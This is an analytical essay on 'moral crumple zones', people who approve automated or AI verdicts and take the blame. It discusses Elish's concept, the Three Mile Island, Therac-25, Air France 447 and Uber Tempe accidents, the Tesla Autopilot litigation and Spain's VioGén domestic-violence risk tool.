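# Moral crumple zones: people who approve AI verdicts and take the blame

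## What a moral crumple zone is, and when an approver is responsible

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. For example, software in a benefits office judges that a claimant has committed fraud, but a human reviewer must approve the verdict before it takes effect. The reviewer has about twenty seconds per case because of the queue, and she sees only a score and two buttons. She approves the verdict, which is wrong, and the claimant loses several months' income. When a journalist asks who made the decision, the office produces a form with the reviewer's name on it.

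She did agree, and she could have pressed the other button. But she had no time to read the file and could not see how the software had reached its score. People in hospitals, insurance companies and armies now hold jobs like hers. An approver, here, is the person whose agreement turns an AI's verdict into a decision. A verdict is any judgement, score or recommendation that a machine prepares for a person to accept or reject. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that the output takes effect only after somebody has acted on it. Oversight is nominal when the review exists on paper but seldom changes an outcome because the approver lacks time, information or authority.

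### Elish's concept

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish posted a preprint on the idea in April 2016 and published the finished article, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*. The metaphor comes from car design, where a crumple zone is the part of the body that folds in a collision to absorb the force and protect the driver. Elish applies it to cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system's reputation. Designers, managers, regulators and software may all share control over the system, but the operator is still held responsible.

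In a moral crumple zone, as Elish uses the term, the structure of the system determines in advance who can be found at fault, without anyone acting out of malice. This differs from scapegoating, where a boss can choose whom to blame after the event, out of malice or convenience. Elish's clearest example is the certification of aircraft autopilots. Under the American standard, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, as decades of research on pilots would predict, the autopilot has still met its standard. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so the pilot is the only part that can have malfunctioned.

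Elish accepts that humans should answer for what machines do, since machines can't, but she objects that "human error" generally refers to the operator's error and seldom to the designer's. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, mostly American, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. These cases are enough to establish a pattern worth naming, but not to estimate how often operators take blame they don't deserve. Elish herself says that some complex systems produce no crumple zone.

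### Wrong readings at Three Mile Island

Her first case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted on March 28, 1979. A relief valve opened correctly to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators worried that the system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency cooling flow, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the flow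 alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, and people can be a moral crumple zone even when they are partly at fault. Her point is that early accounts stopped at the operators' errors. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. A few months later, Time's *Human error is to blame* reported that investigators at the plant's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had reached much the same view. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also asked why. It found deficient training, confusing procedures and a control room that hadn't been designed with accidents in mind. It also found a memo written 13 months before the accident by a senior engineer at Babcock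 & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor. He had noticed operators making the same mistake in an earlier incident and urged that clear instructions go out, but no new instructions followed.

The operators had real controls, but they relied on instrument readings that didn't match the reactor's actual state. An approver is in a similar position whenever the summary on the screen differs from the case it describes.

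### The Therac-25, where the blame went elsewhere

Elish uses the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), as a contrasting case in which the newspapers blamed the computer. Leveson and Turner (1993) count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

What happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986 shows how close the operator came to being an approver. She typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip, changed it to "e" for electron and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. She was quick, and the software had already acted on the first entry. It set up the powerful beam meant for X-rays while the hardware moved into position for electrons. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine paused with the message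 "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P", for "proceed". According to Leveson and Turner, later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, where the prescription was for 180. The patient died five months later. (Elish's summary has the machine releasing a low dose. The display showed a low dose, and the real one was enormous.)

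Pressing "P" was an approval, but the operator had little basis for it. The operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes, as Leveson and Turner note in their sidebar *The Operator Interface*, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that overdosing a patient was virtually impossible. The patient was trying to get off the table in the next room, but the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

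Elish gives several reasons why the operator escaped blame. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer. The operator could learn of the overdose only from a patient's pain. The software had also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island, on Elish's reading, the system worked as designed and the design was at fault. She puts the delay in publicity at nearly two years, though the news report she cites dates from June 1986, about a year after the first known overdose.

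Her explanation leaves out the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital put it back into service. A second patient received a fatal dose on April 11. According to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), Hager and the operator stayed after everyone else had left that evening and retyped the prescription for hours, until Malfunction 54 came up again. The operator's fast typing had triggered the fault. Few approvers get the chance to rerun the case that went wrong, and without that demonstration, the accident could easily have been attributed entirely to how fast she typed and her habit of pressing "P".

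### Blame, legal liability and answerability

Blame is a moral judgement and needs no procedure. The claimant, the newspapers and the reviewer's own colleagues can all blame her by the end of the day. A court decides legal liability, and it may well find against the benefits office without mentioning her. Answerability, a term Elish takes from Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on accountability in computing, is the duty to explain a decision. Someone can be answerable without being at fault. If the reviewer explains that she had twenty seconds and a score, the next question is for whoever set the quota.

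Elish writes about blame, not theories of liability, but she expects blame to affect liability. Public opinion about who was at fault can influence official accident reports, and people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights.

The law can also directly blame the nearest human. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without noticing. The notice showing which station was steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong one had control. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then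 committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

### Control and knowledge

According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, a person is typically morally responsible for an outcome only if they could have made a difference to it (the causal, or control, condition) and knew, or could reasonably have known, what they were doing and what might follow (the epistemic, or knowledge, condition).

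The Tyler operator meets the control condition for pressing "P", since she could have left the key alone. She fails the knowledge condition, because everything on her screen and in her training pointed to a harmless pause. The benefits reviewer also meets the control condition, at least on paper. An approver nearly always does, because the verdict can't take effect without her. Her signature therefore looks damning, and most of the argument about approvers is about knowledge.

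*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller list, with four conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system actually reduces its risks.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options" don't count, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An unattractive option does count.
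- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
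- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrules it whenever it ranks people of color highly.

The first three conditions together are also their definition of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The racist in the admissions office is fully responsible but lacks fitting intentions, and so is useless as a safeguard. If twenty seconds are too few for the benefits reviewer to understand a file, she isn't morally responsible for the wrong verdict, and she was never protecting the claimants either. Her office can justifiably call her a safeguard, or blame her for an error, only if she meets all three conditions.

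This may be a little too neat. An approver who has an hour and the complete file but never opens it doesn't know enough when she approves, so on a strict reading of the definition she isn't responsible. She still meets the ordinary knowledge condition, because she could have known. Sterz and colleagues might reply that knowing the file is there, and what it is for, is knowledge enough. That seems right, but the test then depends on what somebody could have found out in the time available, which is harder to establish afterwards than what she knew. Sterz and colleagues also leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, since different jobs call for different amounts of power and knowledge, and they warn against equating their definition with any legal one.

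Their account lets several people be responsible for the same harm. If the office's managers had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the wrong verdict, they are responsible for it whether or not the reviewer is. The hard cases are those where an automated system causes harm and nobody seems to meet these conditions. Such a harm is called a responsibility gap, an idea that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) credits to a 2004 paper by Matthias. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist. Elish's concept describes how people respond to an apparent gap by blaming the nearest human.

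### Operators and approvers

Most of Elish's examples are people, such as pilots and test drivers, who watch a machine work and must take over when it can no longer handle the situation. An approver instead accepts or rejects the machine's verdict. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between handover, where a human takes control because the system has failed or reached its limits, and error detection, where a human spots a bad output and decides whether to override it.

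The difference matters for blame. In a handover, doing nothing lets the accident continue, the physical situation limits the time to act, and the operator needs manual skills that have faded through reliance on automation. None of this applies to the benefits reviewer. If she does nothing, the verdict doesn't take effect, and her deadline comes from a manager, who could change it and is easier to identify than whoever introduced a software bug. Some jobs fall in between. Elish notes that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would have made them approvers while driving at highway speed.

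Approvers share other problems with control room operators. A misleading display leads an approver into error just as it did the operators in Pennsylvania, and people who see constant trivial warnings learn to click past the serious one. Approvers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. A reviewer who has checked five hundred correct verdicts has a decent reason to skim the next one, so the lapse is harder to condemn, though it is just as dangerous.

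Three Mile Island also shows the risk of trying to fix the problem by having approvers reject more. The emergency cooling had correctly come on by itself, but the operators overrode it.

AI shows signs of the same drift. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review the Therac-25 and other disasters and accuse much current work on AI safety of "laundering responsibility" down to front-line developers and the people who use the tools. Gaube and colleagues write that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do it.

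### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Whether an approver could have met the conditions depends a good deal on why someone gave her the role. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might have for doing so.

| Role | What the person is there for |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit a verdict to unusual circumstances, or counter bias |
| Resilience | To act as a backstop when the system breaks down, or to stop it in an emergency |
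| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision, so that people accept it as legitimate |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the people affected, so that no machine alone decides about them |
| Accountability | To carry the liability or the censure |
| Stand-in | To serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
| Warm body | To keep a human job in existence |
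| Interface | To link the system to its users |

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and policymakers rarely specify which they mean. The roles have very different requirements. A person needs power, information and time to correct errors, but only natural human slowness to add friction, and a warm body only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people now in the loop are stand-ins.

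They write that someone in the accountability role who has "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision" might legitimately be held responsible. That comes close to the first three conditions of Sterz and colleagues, with time made explicit. Someone without any real ability to affect the outcome can still end up with the liability, and they call this person a "liability sponge", a term from an earlier paper by Elish and Tim Hwang. They use "moral crumple zone" more loosely than Elish does, for anyone who absorbs liability in a way that shields somebody else, even if the person absorbing it deserves it. Elish's narrower sense, in which the responsibility has landed on someone with limited control, is better for asking whether the blame is fair.

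The office may have hired the benefits reviewer because a regulator wanted a human somewhere in the process. If so, her role is a formality, and twenty seconds a case is enough for it. But when a verdict turns out to be wrong, people judge her as if the office had hired her to catch mistakes.

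## Operators blamed for automated vehicles in the Air France 447 and Uber crashes

Elish also discusses the Air France 447 and Uber crashes, in which a person had to take over from a machine within seconds. A Paris appeals court has since convicted the airline and the plane's manufacturer, rejecting the argument that the pilots alone had caused the crash. In the Uber case, Arizona prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

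### The last four minutes of Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The plane was an Airbus A330, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to signals from the pilots' sticks. In the usual control mode, called normal law, the computers override any command that would stall the plane. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

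The fullest account of the Air France 447 crash is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The younger, aged 32, was flying.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The copilot said he had the controls. The plane was rolling to the right, and he corrected this with large sideways movements of the stick. He also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds.

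The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. The other copilot called out that they had lost the speeds, saw that the plane was climbing and asked his younger colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose a little, but the plane kept climbing. By then the left-hand speed display was working again, after being wrong for 29 seconds.

The stall warning came back at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot set the engines to maximum thrust and kept pulling back on his stick. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. His colleague briefly took control, but the copilot took it back almost at once without announcing it. As Elish points out, the two sticks on an Airbus don't move together, so neither man could feel what the other was doing.

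The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the copilot was making the stall worse. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the plane was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. The readings were now so extreme that the computers treated them as invalid, which stopped the warning. About half a minute later the copilot began to correct the stall by pushing the nose down. The angle decreased, the readings became valid and the stall warning started again. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

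The BEA sums up the accident as a sequence of six events, five of which are things the crew did or failed to do. It states that its investigations are not meant to apportion blame, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN story that explained only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the probes. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the replacement began two days before the crash. The European regulator had looked into earlier icing incidents and decided not to make the replacement mandatory.

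### Why handovers go wrong

In an emergency, control passes to someone who has spent hours just watching, which human factors researchers call the handover, or handoff, problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Elish cites, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement tends to fail. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts that nobody could work out how to automate.

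One task left to the operator is monitoring. The operator has to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better, and people can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens. Another task is taking over, which requires manual skills that fade without practice. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, since something has already gone wrong. The most reliable systems therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned under manual control, which their successors won't have had the chance to learn.

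The pilots' records fit this fairly well. The captain had flown many types of aircraft, some decades old. Both copilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbuses. The older copilot had 6,547 flying hours but also held an office job at the airline, and he had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current. All three had recently done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but Air France's first Airbus courses for the two copilots hadn't included one.

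Still, nobody measured how well these pilots could fly by hand, and lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours and an older style of training, was in the cockpit for the last two minutes and 46 seconds and didn't recognize the stall either. By then the stall warning, the most obvious clue, was starting and stopping at the wrong times, and the A330 didn't display the angle of attack directly. A more practiced pilot might have avoided the stall but, once in it, might also have failed to diagnose it from those instruments.

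Besides the loss of skill, Elish gives two institutional causes. First, under the certification standard, an autopilot has worked correctly if it hands over control on time, even if the handover goes badly. Second, an American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Its wording has stayed the same for decades, and American courts have consistently upheld it, while computers have taken over more and more of the control. The regulation did not govern a French airliner flying from Brazil to France, so it can't explain what happened to this crew's reputation, but it shows how aviation law can decide who is responsible before an accident happens.

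Elish mentions Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" explains nothing and proposed narrower categories, such as error induced by the aircraft's design. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. The copilots' predicament is a drawback of a system that usually saves lives, which is a reason to train pilots for the rare times when automation hands them control and to judge them less harshly when the handover fails.

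### The trials of Airbus and Air France

According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the Paris appeals court, investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in August 2019, but a chamber of the appeals court overruled them in May 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies on April 17, 2023. It found some "imprudence" on their part but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they appealed ten days after the verdict. On May 21, 2026, after a two-month second trial, the appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

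The court's own list, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults found"), has six entries. Four concern Airbus:

- Airbus did not program the cockpit's warning display to show, in the first seconds, a general message explaining the origin of the failure. In the court's view, it should have done so after the first incidents involving all three probes.
- It did not introduce its stall recovery procedure until after the accident.
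- It kept the loss of the probes in the "major" category of severity. The higher category, "hazardous", would have made it possible to ground the plane.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew, which delayed decisions about training.

The other two concern Air France:

- The airline's training did not prepare crews for what happened on Flight 447.
- It paid too little attention to its own crews' reports of repeated probe icing in 2008 and 2009, and so failed to give pilots the information they needed.

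For each fault, the court finds in much the same words that the negligence contributed indirectly but certainly to creating the situation that allowed the deaths. This follows the wording of article 121-3 of the French Penal Code, which covers people who did not directly cause a harm but helped create the circumstances for it.

AFP, in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), quoted the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That seems inconsistent with the companies having contributed only indirectly, since somebody or something else must then have been the direct cause.

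The two statements are compatible if they are about different questions. The formula describes how each fault led to the deaths, through a crew that was badly prepared and badly informed. The court writes more than once that better information or training would have let the crew react as they should have, which implies that they did not. It rejects only the defense's argument that the pilots' errors were the sole origin of the accident and broke the chain of causes leading back to the companies. "Solely and entirely" then probably refers to who must answer for the crash and pay for it. A report by the German agency dpa, in Newswav's *Air France, Airbus found guilty over 2009 Rio-Paris flight crash*, mentions sole responsibility together with liability for damages, which supports this reading but doesn't settle it.

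Airbus and Air France deny criminal liability and blame pilot error. They are appealing to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law but not the facts. Airbus (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own submissions. Air France similarly says that courts had already ruled out its criminal liability twice (Newswav, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*). The Court of Cassation does not appear to have ruled yet.

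The companies' argument is partly persuasive. Nobody can test whether a better message on the display would have prevented the crash, and one court found the causal link doubtful while another found it certain. But the doubt concerns whether the companies committed a crime, and even the court that acquitted them found that they had been careless. The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, maintained throughout that it was unacceptable to put the responsibility on the pilots alone, and repeats this in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). A criminal court agreed almost 17 years after the crash, in which the pilots had died.

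### The Uber test car in Tempe

Elish reports that Google's self-driving car program changed direction after its engineers concluded that they couldn't reasonably solve the handover problem. Uber's test cars drove themselves around fixed routes but relied on a handover in an emergency, when an employee in the driver's seat had to take over.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

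| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, classifies her as an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
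| 1.2 | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before any emergency braking begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded the record of her earlier movements whenever it reclassified her. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

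Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits after the delay, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system active, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the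 exact numbers are uncertain. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, so the incompatibility must have been fixable. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the center console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it.

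Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone. A camera inside the car had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before the trip, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. Vasquez told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she was using the tablet on which drivers report problems, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The phone on the console was outside the camera's view, so the video can't show which screen she was watching. The change of story doesn't help her, but if her lawyers were right, she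 was at least distracted by something connected with her job.

The NTSB, which like the BEA does not officially assign blame, named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually gets things right. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

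Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It had originally put two people in each car but later removed one. It had recordings that showed whether drivers were watching the road but rarely checked them. Vasquez had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and had received a reward for her performance a few months before the crash.

### One guilty plea and no charges against Uber

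Within days of the crash, Elish recounts, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and refused to rule out charges against the backup driver, Vasquez. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

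At the hearing, LAist reports, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her there without a second employee, making a crash only a matter of time. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Uber wasn't a defendant, so he could use its failings only to argue for a lighter sentence. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the different accounts of the phones.

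Elish published when Vasquez was still facing only possible charges, and she treated the case as an emerging moral crumple zone. She was right about criminal liability. The NTSB had faulted the driver, the company, the pedestrian and the state, but only the driver was convicted.

### A jury that split the fault with Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

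In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The award against the company was about $243 million: $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

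Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that the driver's negligence, not the car's design, caused the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a supporting brief in July 2026, objecting among other things to a legal duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal appears to be still pending.

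That last argument confuses how much blame the driver deserves with whether the manufacturer deserves punishment. A driver can deserve most of the blame for a crash while the manufacturer deserves punishment for its own share, if that share was bad enough. The appeals court has to decide whether Tesla's was. But the case shows that a jury can put most of the fault on a man who was groping for his phone at 62 mph and still consider what the manufacturer contributed. Tesla itself had sent mixed messages. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying in 2015 that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, and in the same remarks that they had to keep them on it.

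### Could the operators have prevented the crashes?

The operators in all three cases could have prevented the crashes, which is the most natural objection to calling any of them a moral crumple zone. The Paris court cites experts who thought Flight 447 was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain came back, more than a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. McGee could have avoided his crash by leaving his phone on the floor.

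Vasquez would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car doing 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in just over a second at full speed. If Vasquez needed a second and a half to react, she could have noticed Herzberg about three seconds later than the radar did and still have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

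That margin, however, assumes that she would have braked as soon as she saw somebody in the road. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the car gave no sign that it had failed to recognize a pedestrian. A driver who waited two or three seconds for the car to slow down by itself would have used up most of the time she had.

The operators therefore meet the control condition, but so do many others. Airbus could have issued the stall procedure earlier, Air France could have acted on its own crews' reports, and Uber could have kept the second employee in the car. The objection refutes the claim that the operators had no control, but Elish claims only that their control was limited.

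The cases differ in the operators' knowledge and self-control. The Air France copilot had seconds to make sense of wrong speeds, an unfamiliar control mode and a warning that stopped when the danger was greatest. He deserves some criticism, because his early inputs were bad flying and his colleague told him to descend. But most of the blame he received in the headlines belonged elsewhere, because his employer had hardly trained him for this situation and the instruments that might have shown him his mistake misled him.

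Vasquez deserved some of the blame on any version of the facts, because she knew she was supposed to watch the road and no display misled her about that. Her best defense is that the dullness of the job took away her self-control, which is the third condition of Sterz and colleagues. The NTSB gives this some support by calling her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But it is a better excuse for daydreaming than for streaming a television show, which takes a deliberate act to start.

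The same evidence counts more heavily against Uber. A company with 254 test drivers in one city can predict that some of them will look away, even if it can't predict who or when, and Uber had a camera pointed at every one of them. Vasquez is responsible for looking at a phone, but no criminal court has ever considered Uber's responsibility for testing cars on public roads in such a way that one employee's five seconds of inattention could kill someone.

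## Officials who approve algorithmic decisions, and the laws that require them

Unlike a pilot or a test driver, an official who approves a score is often there because a law or policy bars fully automated decisions. Spanish police have worked this way since 2007 with VioGén, a tool that estimates how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. The estimate affects how much protection the woman gets.

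### How VioGén works

Spain's interior ministry developed VioGén, which went into use in July 2007, according to the country's equality ministry. The fullest outside account is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. Eticas never got access to the interior ministry's data, so it relied on public records and on interviews with women who had gone through the system, their lawyers and support groups.

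When a woman files a complaint, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, marking each as present or not. The software adds up the indicators' weights and assigns one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. In an earlier version, a dozen indicators counted double as warning signs of homicide, including death threats, extreme jealousy and the woman's belief that the man might kill her.

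At the lowest risk levels, officers occasionally and discreetly check on the woman, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. They also send the score to the prosecutors and judges who handle her case. They reassess the risk with a second form, within 72 hours if it is extreme and every 60 days if it is low.

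The designers set the cutoffs between levels partly according to police resources. For the earlier version of the form, they wanted few dangerous cases to fall below the first cutoff, but they also wanted the number of cases at each level to match the protection available. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels and 0.02 percent were at the highest. An officer who accepts a low score therefore also accepts the designers' decision about how to ration protection.

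Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. Eticas cites a 2014 study in which they left it unchanged 95 percent of the time. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure ten years later, in an article reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have been repeating the 2014 figure.

A 95 percent acceptance rate doesn't prove that the oversight is nominal, because the officer has filled in the form herself and may often agree with a sound score for good reasons. But heavy workloads seem to explain some of the agreement. Eticas cites research showing that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic gave them more work. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) points out that police have used the tool so heavily for so long that it is hard to tell how much they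 contribute themselves.

Letting officers raise a risk score but not lower it makes sense as a precaution, since underestimating the risk can lead to a death, while overestimating it wastes police time. But the rule also makes the officer look guilty when a woman with a low score dies, because the file shows that the officer could have raised the score and didn't.

### Deaths after a low score

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women who had been assessed by VioGén, according to government figures reported by The Star. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. About 8 percent of all women scored as negligible risk have reported further harm, as have 14 percent of those scored as low risk.

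The 55 deaths are weaker evidence against the score than they appear, because most women get a low score. The two lowest levels held 87 percent of active cases in 2021, compared with 56 percent of the women in the judicial review. These figures cover different periods and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the score separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. It may work even better than the figures suggest, if protection saved some of the women with high scores. Still, more than half of those killed were at levels where the police do least, and only an officer who noticed something the form had missed could have raised their level.

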